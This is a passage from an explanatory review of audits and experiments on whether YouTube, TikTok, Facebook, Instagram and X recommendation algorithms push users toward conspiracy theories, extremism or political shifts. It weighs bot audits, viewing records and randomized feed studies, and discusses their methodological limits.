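Schellingerhout's accounts recovered much less than Tomlein's. After 15 ordinary videos, they were in most cases still getting significantly more conspiracy recommendations than accounts that had never watched conspiracy videos. Tomlein's accounts had watched 40 debunking videos, and an ordinary video gives no sign that the viewer has rejected the theory. Tomlein's second set of recommendations also came from beside debunking videos, so some of the improvement may reflect the video on the screen and would disappear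 when the viewer opened something else. Schellingerhout's recommendations came from home pages, which better show how long past viewing affects what YouTube recommends, and the effect seems to last for a while.

### Accounts with other interests

Few people begin by watching 15 conspiracy videos in a row. Haroon and colleagues instead trained their sock puppets on political videos from politicians, journalists and news outlets. There were five kinds of puppet, from very left to very right. To place a video on this scale, the team looked at who had shared it on Twitter and counted the well-known left-wing figures (L) and right-wing figures (R) that those people followed:

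Slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A video whose sharers follow 90 figures on the right and 10 on the left would have a slant of 0.8. Each trained puppet opened its home page, then started from a random training video and followed the "up next" recommendations through 20 more.

The puppets' home pages matched their training. The first recommendation was very left for 58% of the very-left puppets and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. But following successive recommendations hardly made the videos more extreme. The average slant of very-left videos shown to very-left puppets moved from −0.75 to −0.79, and that of very-right videos shown to very-right puppets moved from 0.77 to 0.79. A 2022 draft of the paper described the recommendations as "increasingly radical", but the published version reports no meaningful increase in extremity, which fits the numbers better.

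The team also checked the recommendations against lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had put in categories such as conspiracy, QAnon, alt-right, socialist and religious conservative. It called all of these channels problematic, and their share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. The share from conspiracy channels must have been smaller, since many socialists and religious conservatives promote no conspiracy theories. But the lists covered fewer of the channels recommended at later steps, so the team probably missed some problematic ones.

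Still, 36.1% of the puppets encountered at least one such channel, including 32% of those trained on centrist videos. Both results can hold because a viewer sees many recommendations. If each has a 1.5% chance of coming from a problematic channel, someone who sees 30 has a 36% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.985³⁰). "More than a third of users encounter problematic channels" and "at least 97% of recommendations are harmless" can therefore both be true, and each side of the dispute can cite the one it prefers.

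*Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, a Brookings study by Brown and colleagues, used real people instead of bots. Participants opened YouTube with their own accounts and followed its recommendations, using a fixed rule for which one to click. The accounts had real viewing histories, but participants didn't choose what to click during the study. About 3% of them ended up in a rabbit hole. Brown's team defined a rabbit hole by political ideology, so we don't know how many participants would have reached conspiracy videos. YouTube had about two billion monthly users in 2020, and 3% of them would be 60 million people, but only if they resembled the participants and kept clicking by the rule.

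Viewers can also find conspiracy videos through search. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) reports an audit of false election fraud claims on YouTube, using data collected by real users. Search results contained more videos opposing these claims than supporting them, especially for searches about fraud in presidential elections. Search results for Tomlein's bots likewise changed little after the bots watched 40 conspiracy videos. Chaslot's worst examples in 2016 began with a search, so YouTube has probably improved its search results since then.

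### The audits of 2026

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, gave bots a competing interest in cooking alongside a polarising subject. In September 2025 they set up accounts for each of four subjects: a flat earth, vaccines, climate change and US politics. Half of the accounts for each subject took one side and half took the other. Each account first searched for its subject and watched 25 videos that suited its side. For the next 15 days it spent about an hour a day on TikTok's main feed, where a language model judged each video as it appeared. The bot watched, liked and bookmarked videos that suited its side or were about cooking, and skipped everything else.

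Cooking videos took over most of the feeds, but they never displaced political videos in the feeds of the politics accounts. Over the 15 days, the eight climate accounts received a total of six videos on their subject, the eight vaccine accounts 126, the eight flat-earth accounts 735, and the eight politics accounts 5,117. Flat-earth videos became more common for about five days before cooking videos overtook them. Accounts that had searched for anti-vaccine videos later received an average of two videos about vaccines, for or against.

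The researchers checked hashtags and found that vaccines were about as popular a subject as US politics, so popularity alone doesn't explain the gap. TikTok may have limited videos on subjects that attract misinformation, or removed many of them before the audit began. The bots also rewarded every recipe, which may account for much of the result. A flat-earther who scrolled past recipes might have kept his flat-earth feed for much longer. Still, most people have other interests, and this audit suggests that those interests can crowd a conspiracy theory out of the feed when the platform allows it.

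YouTube can also learn about people from what they read elsewhere, because many websites contain Google's tracking software. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) tested whether reading false news on other sites changes YouTube's recommendations. They had 100 simulated, logged-out users visit articles on other sites, then compared the text of the recommended videos with claims that fact-checkers had rated false. The average similarity rose by 0.0134, on a scale from −1 to 1, in a browser that allowed tracking, and didn't rise in one that blocked it. The change is tiny, and a video that debunks a claim uses much the same words as one that promotes it, so this early result doesn't show that YouTube recommended more falsehoods.

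In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) studied the news section of YouTube in France, using data from the presidential campaign of early 2022. Their software ran more than 12,000 sessions, each with no viewing history. Among recommended videos by politicians with a clear party position, over 99% came from the far left or the far right. Videos by far-left politicians received 444,116 recommendations, those by far-right politicians 150,927, and those by centrists 643.

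Politicians at the extremes were already prominent in YouTube's first list of recommendations, and this pattern grew only slightly over the next four steps. Some of the politicians were very popular on YouTube, so the study can't establish whether the system favoured them or whether centrists had uploaded little that anyone watched. It measured the prominence of politicians and did not measure conspiracy content.

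### Why the results differ

Conspiracy videos reached 58% of the home page in Schellingerhout's audit, while all of Haroon's problematic channels together never exceeded 2.5% of recommendations. Both teams studied YouTube after the 2019 change, so most of the gap probably comes from what their bots did. Schellingerhout's bots watched conspiracy videos and then looked for more, while Haroon's watched political news and then whatever came next. Schellingerhout's result therefore describes how YouTube treats someone already interested in conspiracy content, and Haroon's is closer to what other viewers experience.

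The effects of the other differences are harder to separate. Schellingerhout's accounts were logged in and Haroon's weren't, but none of these teams ran the same bots both logged in and logged out, so we can't say how much that matters. Hussein's team found that a user's location and demographic details affected recommendations only once the account had a viewing history. This suggests that audits using accounts with no viewing history, such as those by Faddoul, Ribeiro and Figeac, miss a good deal of what happens to regular users. Faddoul's audit also looked only one step ahead, so it could detect conspiracy videos in the first list of recommendations but not a slow drift towards them over 20 videos.

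The year is the most important difference between these audits for judging the claim that YouTube used to lead ordinary viewers into conspiracy theories. Only Faddoul's team collected recommendations from just before the change, and it found about three times as many conspiracy videos at the end of 2018 as at the low point of 2019. None of these audits trained personalized accounts in 2016 or 2017, and nobody can do so now. The later results make it look unlikely that YouTube strongly pulls uninterested viewers towards conspiracy videos today, but they can't rule out that it did when Cain was watching.

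Like any audit, these studies don't measure what people would choose to watch or what they would believe. Haroon's puppets always played the next video, and Ribeiro's simulated viewer chose at random, whereas a person can choose among the recommendations or stop watching. Brown's participants were real people, but they followed a rule when choosing what to click.

Tomlein's team checked the beliefs of one group, the researchers who had labelled the videos, because it worried about how so much misinformation might affect them. None of them showed a tendency towards conspiracy thinking in a survey at the end. But they were a handful of specialists who had watched the videos to find errors, so we can infer little from their results about how the same videos would affect Marta.

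## How much of what people watch is their own choice?

Records of what Americans watched on YouTube show that few of them visit extremist channels, and that most viewing of those channels comes from a tiny group who subscribe to such channels. This fits a demand-side explanation better than a rabbit-hole one. But the records rarely show how those viewers first became interested. They also measure extremist or partisan viewing and include little on conspiracy videos specifically.

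### Who watches extremist channels

In the second half of 2020, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues paid 1,181 Americans to install a browser extension for their study, *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022). The extension logged the pages people opened and saved a copy of each YouTube video page, including the recommendations and the subscribe button, so the team knew what YouTube had offered people as well as what they picked.

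The team used lists from earlier researchers and anti-hate groups to look for 290 extremist channels, such as those of David Duke and Stefan Molyneux, whose self-help video Cain remembered. It also looked for 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. Joe Rogan's was the most prominent. Most of the channels on both lists are right-wing, and the team did not select them for promoting conspiracy theories.

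During the study, 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. That is about seven people in this sample, so any finding about the heaviest viewers depends on a very small group.

People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of the views of extremist videos. Nearly half of all views of these videos came straight after a visit to a page outside YouTube, only slightly more than the 41% for ordinary videos. Prior attitudes also predicted viewing. Most participants had answered questions in 2018 about hostile sexism, such as whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain of discrimination. The study's model predicts that an otherwise typical person with the lowest score would watch 0.08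 minutes of extremist videos a week, and one with the highest score would watch 51 minutes.

The team also counted rabbit holes, which it defined as cases where a person followed a recommendation from a milder kind of channel to an alternative or extremist video without subscribing to any channel of that kind. This happened in 0.01% of video visits. 3% of participants did it at least once, and 1% did so for extremist videos alone. According to Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, about 247 million Americans regularly use YouTube, and 1% of them would be about 2.5 million people.

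But hardly any of those people would have watched for long. Participants who saw an extremist video without subscribing to any extremist channel spent an average of 0.04 minutes a week on such videos, or less than a minute over the whole study. Even so, they made about half of the clicks on recommendations for extremist videos, so recommendations did reach people outside the committed audience.

The study probably misses some viewing, since it didn't cover phones, and the volunteers leaned more Democratic than the survey sample they came from (51% versus 37%). A bigger problem is that a subscription shows what a person wants now but not how he came to want it. If a recommendation introduced a man to Molyneux in 2016 and he subscribed, this study would count him in 2020 as someone who sought Molyneux out. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization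 effects* raises the same objection. Even the 2018 attitudes could partly result from earlier viewing, as Chen's team acknowledges.

### Viewing before YouTube's change

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used desktop browsing records for 309,813 YouTube users, collected by the audience research company Nielsen from January 2016 to December 2019. Three of those four years came before YouTube changed its recommendations, so the records cover the period in dispute. The study sorted political channels from far left to far right. Its far-right category included white supremacist channels and some that promoted conspiracy theories such as QAnon, so it comes closer to measuring conspiracy content than most measures do.

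In an average month, far-right videos dominated the political viewing of about 0.05% of users. That group shrank slightly after the end of 2016, but the far-right share of all time spent on YouTube rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019.

To see how people reached each video, the team checked which page they had opened just before it:

| Page opened just before the video | Far-right videos | Centrist videos | Mainstream left videos |
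|---|---|---|---|
| Another website | 41% | 40% | 34% |
| Another YouTube video | 36% | 32% | 40% |
| YouTube's home page | 8% | 9% | 11% |
| A channel's page | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| Search | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Other | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The team emphasizes that most far-right views did not follow another YouTube video. But it counts the home page among the other routes, although YouTube fills that page with recommendations. If we add the two rows, recommendations could have led to as many as 44% of far-right views, and perhaps more, because the method can mistake a video opened in a second tab for one reached from an outside site. That share is large but smaller than the 51% for mainstream left-wing news, so far-right channels don't seem to have depended on recommendations more than others did.

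If following recommendations led people to the far right, far-right videos should also have become more common later in a sitting. In sittings of 20 videos or more, they were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. This is good evidence against the version of the rabbit hole in which someone starts with the news and is watching white nationalists by the end of the same evening. We can't infer much from it about Cain, whose views changed over years. About 80% of sittings consisted of a single video, and a viewer could drift a little further each week without the change being visible in any one sitting.

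The monthly records give some idea of slower changes. Critics suspected that the channels the team called "anti-woke", which overlap heavily with Chen's alternative channels, were a gateway to the far right. Of the people who mainly watched anti-woke channels in one month, 2% mainly watched far-right channels the next, while 6% of those who mainly watched far-right channels moved the other way. But the anti-woke audience became much larger than the far-right one, so the numbers of people moving in each direction may have been closer than the percentages suggest.

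Far-right viewers also looked for similar material elsewhere. They were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites. Budak and colleagues describe the same pattern across platforms in their review, where exposure to false and extreme content is rare on average and heavily concentrated. Less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019, and 1% of Twitter users received 80% of the exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 election. (The review also says that 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels in 2020, but Chen's paper, which it cites, gives far lower figures.)

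This material can reach a large number of people even if most of them see very little of it. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, and many newspapers repeated the number. Those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their feeds.

Material that the average user rarely sees can still do harm. Julie Millican of Media Matters, a group that monitors far-right misinformation, told Popular Science that radicalization can have deadly consequences even if it affects only a small share of users. Budak and her co-authors also want platforms to be held accountable for what they deliver to the heaviest consumers. Their evidence comes mostly from the United States and Western Europe. They expect people elsewhere to see more false and extreme content, partly because platforms do less to remove it there. In 2020, only 13%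 of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing misleading content went to content outside the United States.

### Supply and demand

Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, argue that the audience for far-right videos existed before it appeared on YouTube in the 2010s but had little to watch, so an algorithm didn't need to create it. Television executives would not have given a white nationalist a programme, but on YouTube he could make one alone with a laptop, and fans could pay him directly through donations during live broadcasts or monthly pledges. To explain the demand, Munger and Phillips point to men without work or company, who had time to fill and were open to somebody who claimed to know the cause of their troubles.

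Munger and Phillips called the opposing view the "zombie bite" theory because it treats ordinary viewers as people a video can infect. Horta Ribeiro (2019), who had just led the audit of radicalization pathways, found their criticism interesting.

Munger and Phillips counted uploads and views for 35 right-wing channels. Views of videos from the alt-right and the milder Alt-lite rose until about 2016 and fell steeply from the middle of 2017, even though these creators kept uploading more. Over the same period, mainstream conservatives such as Ben Shapiro uploaded far more videos than before, and their views grew or held steady. Munger and Phillips suggest that many alt-right viewers had never been white nationalists, but had watched because the alt-right was the closest thing to conservatism on YouTube, and left when conservatives arrived.

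The fall began a year and a half before YouTube's January 2019 announcement, which counts against the idea that recommendations kept pushing people further right until YouTube intervened. However, YouTube could have made other changes in 2017 that it didn't announce. The data also exclude channels that YouTube had suspended or their owners had deleted. Munger and Phillips call their explanation a hypothesis that fits the trends, and view counts can't support much more than that.

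Their account also allows recommendations some influence. They say YouTube matched viewers with videos efficiently, so people with unusual tastes no longer had to search for long. Suppose Marta has distrusted NASA for years but has never heard anyone argue that the moon landings were faked. If YouTube then recommends a video that says so, she is already receptive to it, but she might never have found it on her own.

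More determined viewers would probably find fringe content anyway. Amazon and other companies took Parler, a social network popular with the far right, offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Research that Budak and colleagues review found that this had no discernible effect on how much fringe content its users consumed overall, because they moved to similar sites.

### What the counterfactual bots found

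Hosseinmardi and colleagues used counterfactual bots to try to separate what a person wants from what the platform supplies. They started with the browsing data of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022, and picked out histories of 120 consecutive videos watched by frequent YouTube users. They chose 125 of these histories, 32 from viewers of centrist news and 93 from viewers of far-right channels, who are so rare that a random sample would have contained almost none.

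For each history, four bots logged in to separate Google accounts and watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three each followed a rule for 60 videos. One always played the top recommendation beside the video, another picked at random from the first 30 recommendations there, and the third picked at random from the first 15 on the home page. The team ran the experiment two or three times for most histories.

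Each video received a partisanship score based on its channel. Zero is neutral, positive scores are to the right, and the team counted anything above 0.16 as far right. It then calculated:

Preference = partisanship of what the user watched − partisanship of what the system alone served

Suppose a man's last 60 videos have an average score of 0.12, while the bot that followed the top recommendation watched videos averaging 0.05. His preference is the difference, 0.07, which means he watched videos further right than those YouTube would have served him. If the bot's videos had averaged 0.15, his preference would be −0.03, and YouTube's recommendations would have been further right than what he watched.

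The gap in the real results was positive on average. In a model that accounted for earlier viewing, the baseline gap was 0.047 for the home page, 0.029 for the top recommendation and 0.016 for random picks beside the video. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the number of far-right videos in a person's history. So the heaviest viewers of far-right channels would have watched more moderate videos if they had followed YouTube's recommendations.

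The team found similar results for far-left viewers, and for bots that subscribed to the channels their human counterpart watched most. The results were also similar when the team replaced partisanship with a score for how strongly a channel presents itself as anti-establishment, which is probably its closest measure of conspiracy content.

The bot experiment also helped explain why, in the earlier browsing study, people who watched several far-right videos in one sitting watched more of them in the following days. Either their interest could have grown or YouTube could have reacted to what they watched. In the bot experiment, the gap between what the person watched and what YouTube recommended widened after most of these sittings, which suggests that the person's interest had grown and the recommendations had not adjusted to match.

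In a second experiment, bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 videos and then switched to the history of someone who watched mostly moderate videos. Far-right recommendations stopped appearing beside the videos after about 30 videos from the second history, but a few remained on the home page even after 90. Home page recommendations moderated more slowly when the bot had first watched 120 far-right videos. Similarly, the home pages of Schellingerhout's accounts still showed extra conspiracy videos after 15 ordinary ones. As with Tomlein's bots, the video on screen may partly explain why the recommendations beside it changed quickly.

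### Choosing from YouTube's list

The formula treats the whole gap as the user's preference, but the user was choosing from YouTube's recommendations. Suppose one of the 15 videos on Marta's home page is always about the moon hoax, and she always clicks on it. After 60 clicks she has watched 60 hoax videos, while a bot that picks at random has watched about four. If we applied the formula to hoax videos instead of partisanship, it would count the difference as Marta's preference, even though YouTube recommended every video she watched.

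The experiment compares a person using YouTube's recommendations with a bot that follows them blindly. To know how much the recommendations add, we would also need to compare that person with the same person on a YouTube without recommendations. The results are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes passive viewers towards the extremes, but weaker evidence against the idea that it helps keen viewers find what they want.

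The first 60 videos show what a person was watching in 2021 or 2022, but YouTube may have helped form a taste for those videos years earlier. Because the bots start from those videos, the experiment can't detect how anyone acquired that taste. Hosseinmardi's team also says that its findings apply only to the years after 2019.

The partisanship score could also miss conspiracy content, since many flat-earth channels would probably score close to zero. If a bot moved from a far-right commentator to a flat-earther, its average score would fall, and YouTube would appear to have had a moderating influence. The check on anti-establishment channels makes this less worrying, but a channel can attack the establishment without alleging a conspiracy.

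Finally, an average over 125 people could hide a few whom the system pushed in the opposite direction. The bots also replayed months of viewing in two or three days, and the viewing histories came from desktop computers. These details probably matter less than the choice of comparison, which would remain a problem with any number of bots.

### Do creators follow their audiences?

What viewers click on may also affect which videos creators make next. In *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024), Munger argues that "demand creates its own supply". A YouTuber can see at once from views, likes and comments which video did well, so he makes more like it. His audience gets used to that and rewards something stronger, and creator and audience radicalize each other. Munger thinks this applies especially to independent YouTubers, who depend on a close relationship with their fans.

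Chandio and Nithyanand tested whether changes in what people watched came before or after changes in what channels uploaded. They collected the viewing of the 52 people who had become more extreme, meaning readier to support illegal or violent action for their cause. They also collected everything uploaded over the year by 34 channels that this group watched unusually heavily. These channels used 39.8% more angry language than channels the group watched less than expected. About 70% of the 34 were news channels, and they included well-known channels such as CNN, Fox, MSNBC and Ben Shapiro's.

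The paper then uses a Granger test to check whether the anger in recent uploads helps to predict the anger in what people watch today, beyond what their earlier viewing predicts, and whether viewing helps to predict uploads in the same way. For the 52, uploads helped to predict viewing for anger, language about power and language about outsiders, with delays of three to five days. Viewing helped to predict uploads only for anger. The paper concludes that producers mostly lead and audiences follow, but that for anger the influence runs both ways.

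That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A Granger test shows what comes first but doesn't establish cause, as the paper acknowledges. When Russia invaded Ukraine, channels posted angry videos within hours and viewers watched angry videos over the following days. The war could have caused both. The study ran 24 tests and reported the delay that gave the strongest result for each, which makes chance findings more likely. Six of the tests were significant. It's also hard to see how 52 people could have influenced Fox or CNN, unless their viewing tracked that of a much larger audience.

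The results also don't contradict Munger. A delay of a few days can show how news channels and their viewers react to events, but a YouTuber may take years to learn what his fans will reward. If he learns this partly from which of his videos YouTube promotes, recommendations could make the available videos more extreme without steering any one viewer towards them. The counterfactual bots would miss this effect, because the copied user and the bots that followed recommendations were all watching videos that creators had already made.

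## Does changing a feed change what its users believe?

Experiments that randomly assign people different feeds can show whether a feed changes their minds, which records of what people watch can't. In most of these experiments, political attitudes hardly moved even when the feeds changed a great deal. The main exception is a 2023 experiment on X, in which people who switched the ranking algorithm on became slightly more conservative, although people who switched it off did not become more liberal. None of the experiments had belief in conspiracy theories as a main outcome, but a few included questions about false claims similar to conspiracy theories.

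The studies mostly report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the group to ahead of 54% of it. An effect of 0.5 would move that person ahead of 69%.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

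Three of the experiments changed people's feeds for three months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and gave some of them a chronological feed, with the newest posts at the top. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and some moved to TikTok and YouTube, which also have recommendation algorithms. The chronological feed did not significantly reduce polarization in their views on issues or affective polarization (liking one's own party much more than the other).

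On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds, according to Iyer, and reduced uncivil content by almost half. So in late 2020, Facebook's algorithm showed people less from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed would have.

Bagchi and colleagues objected in a 2024 letter to the journal Science that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation, so the experiment did not test the algorithm people normally used. Guess's team replied that its paper had already warned that the results might differ at another time. The experiment is still a fair test of the feed Facebook ran in late 2020, but if the measures mainly reduced false posts in the ranked feed, the comparison would make that feed look better than it usually is. The project's other experiments took place in the same months,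 so the objection applies to them too.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes another experiment by Guess's team, with about 23,000 Facebook users. For some of them, the team hid every post that a friend, group or page had reshared. These users saw less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less partisan news. They did not become less polarized, and within the sample they knew less about recent events, because reshared posts had also brought them accurate news.

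*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users. For some of them, the team pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that Facebook's software judged to share the user's politics. Such posts made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% for the other participants. The team measured eight outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and beliefs about misconduct in the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the team could rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any outcome. The team also tested for effects in particular groups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge, and none of the 272 estimates was significant.

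The experiment changed people's feeds a lot but their political reading only a little. The average person in the treated group saw 92 posts a day from like-minded sources instead of 143. Most of those posts weren't political. If about 7% were, as in the median Facebook user's whole feed, the experiment removed only three or four political posts a day. People also clicked on, liked or shared a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw.

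In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) tested the most drastic change, having people leave the platform altogether. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to deactivate for only the first of those weeks. Deactivation had no significant effect on affective polarization, views on issues or confidence in the election, and the team could rule out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations on the last two. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Trump, but the result just missed the threshold the team had set in advance.

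People who left Facebook spent about 11 more minutes a day on other social media and news apps, roughly a quarter of the time they would have spent on Facebook's app, so they may have seen some of the same content there. An earlier and much smaller experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, did find that leaving Facebook reduced polarization on issues by 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott's team suggests that the 2020 campaign may have exposed people to so much politics from other sources that leaving one platform made little difference.

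### Changing YouTube's recommendations

The Facebook experiments mostly removed something that critics think is harmful. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, instead gave some people more slanted recommendations than YouTube would have. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants answered a survey and came back a week later to watch a first video. They then chose each next video from four recommendations, and could watch up to five videos in total. Some people got an even mix of both sides of the issue, while others got recommendations mostly from the same side as the video they had just watched.

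The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site. They had little effect on people's opinions about the two policies, their trust in news media or their affective polarization. The 2023 paper covers three experiments with 7,851 people, and the published version, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), covers four with nearly 9,000.

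Because the team controlled the recommendations, it could test a more slanted system than the one YouTube has run since its 2019 change. But participants watched for only one sitting, whereas Caleb Cain watched for years. Most Americans have also heard arguments about gun control for years, so five more videos are unlikely to surprise them much. A video arguing that the moon landings were faked might have more effect on someone who had never heard the argument. The team says its results don't rule out effects from long exposure or on especially susceptible people.

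Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, studied people using their own YouTube accounts. They recruited 2,142 frequent users, who installed a browser extension for a month, and analysed the 1,188 who watched enough videos. For some users, during two of the four weeks, the extension played a video from a reliable news channel in the background every ten minutes so that YouTube would infer an interest in news.

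The extension raised news from 7.9% to 16.4% of these people's recommendations, and news rose from 4.5% to 18.7% of the videos they watched. In the week after the extension stopped doing this, news still made up 8.7% of what they watched. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, which had no measurable effect. So recommendations can lead people to watch things they weren't looking for, which is hard to explain by demand alone. But people still chose among the recommendations. Before the experiment, YouTube recommended videos with an average slant of 0.35 to very conservative participants, on the scale Haroon's audit used, and they watched videos averaging 0.59.

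The extra news had no detectable effect on affective polarization, political participation or support for democratic norms. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on viewing. The team assigned the extension at random, but it tested for these effects by comparing people who had watched different amounts of news, which also depended on their interests. Two weeks may also have been too short for an effect to appear.

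### Switching X's algorithm on

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The other, the default, showed posts that X's algorithm chose and ordered, including some from accounts they didn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). They randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September.

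Before the experiment, 3,759 of these people had been using the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one. The team could therefore measure two things separately: what happens when people who don't use the algorithm switch it on, and what happens when people who do use it switch it off. These are some of the results at the end:

| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Switched algorithm on | Algorithm throughout | Switched algorithm off |
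|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's policy priorities that Republicans stress, such as immigration | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Think the criminal investigations into Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Don't have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

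All four differences between the first two groups are statistically significant, and none of those between the last two is. The team also combined all its questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (plausible range 0.04 to 0.21), enough to make someone in the middle of the group more conservative than 55% of it. Switching the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. That comparison had more than three times as many participants, so an effect of 0.12 in the opposite direction would have been easy to detect.

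Neither people's party affiliation nor their affective polarization changed. The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. However, the team warns that the sample is too small to compare these groups reliably.

In the table, people who had used the algorithm for only seven weeks look much like those who had used it all along, and on Zelensky the two groups are almost identical. We would expect this if the algorithm had already influenced its regular users before the experiment began. This doesn't prove that it did, because people who choose the chronological feed differ from other users in ways that could also affect their politics.

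### Why switching it off may do nothing

Gauthier's team suggests that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it influences which accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% of those in the chronological feed. News organizations wrote 11.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of those in the chronological feed. The algorithm also showed somewhat more conservative posts to Democrats and to everyone else.

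People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear in their chronological feed. After the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on, which they were no longer using, contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had kept the chronological setting. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed.

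Suppose Marta joins X, and in her first month the algorithm shows her a lively activist who thinks NASA is a racket. She follows him. Three years later, researchers switch her to a chronological feed for seven weeks and then ask about her opinions. She still sees the activist's posts because she follows him, so her opinions stay the same and the researchers find that the algorithm has no effect. They have correctly measured its additional effect in her fourth year, but it may have already changed her opinions in her first.

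This weakens the conclusions we can draw from the Facebook and Instagram experiments. Everyone in them already had an account, and the people who got a chronological feed kept their friends, pages and groups, some of which they may have found through Facebook's suggestions. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content for ethical reasons, and they also acknowledge that adding more of it might increase polarization by more than removing it would lower it. They found, however, that the effects were no different for people who had joined Facebook more recently, which is slight evidence against the idea that the algorithm's influence builds up over the years.

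Deactivation avoids part of this problem because it also stops posts from the accounts a person follows. Gauthier and colleagues think this may explain why leaving Facebook reduced polarization in 2018 and may have lost Trump some votes in 2020, while switching off the algorithm had neither effect. Even so, someone who formed an opinion on Facebook years ago might not lose it during five or six weeks away.

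### How far to trust the result from X

The evidence that switching the algorithm on has an effect comes from 1,206 people, only 580 of whom switched. The evidence about whom they followed comes from the 556 who let the team look at their accounts. All of them had chosen the chronological feed over X's default. They were on average slightly older than the other participants, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news.

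The team adjusted its figures so that the two groups matched on traits like these, and the results stayed much the same. It could not adjust for traits it hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. People who avoid algorithms may react more strongly when they are paid to use one. If so, switching the algorithm on might affect a typical user less than these results suggest, and switching it on and off might have had different effects because the groups contained different kinds of people, rather than because of the accounts they followed. The team can't rule this out, and it can't show that following the activists changed people's opinions, since seeing the activists' posts could have caused both the follows and the change in opinion.

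The team surveyed people before the experiment and at the end of the seven weeks, but not later. Regular users kept their opinions after switching off, and the team infers from this that the effect persists. That is reasonable, but a survey a few months later of the people who had switched on would have been better evidence.

The direction of the effect probably depends on the platform. Elon Musk had bought Twitter the year before, and its algorithm was promoting conservative posts. An earlier study found that the algorithm favoured right-wing content even before he took over. An algorithm that promoted other content might move opinions in another direction or not at all, so we can't apply the 0.12 figure to YouTube or to conspiracy theories.

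Another experiment on X shows that reducing hostile political content can sometimes change how users feel about the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension moved posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up the feed for some people and down for others. People who saw fewer of these posts came to feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

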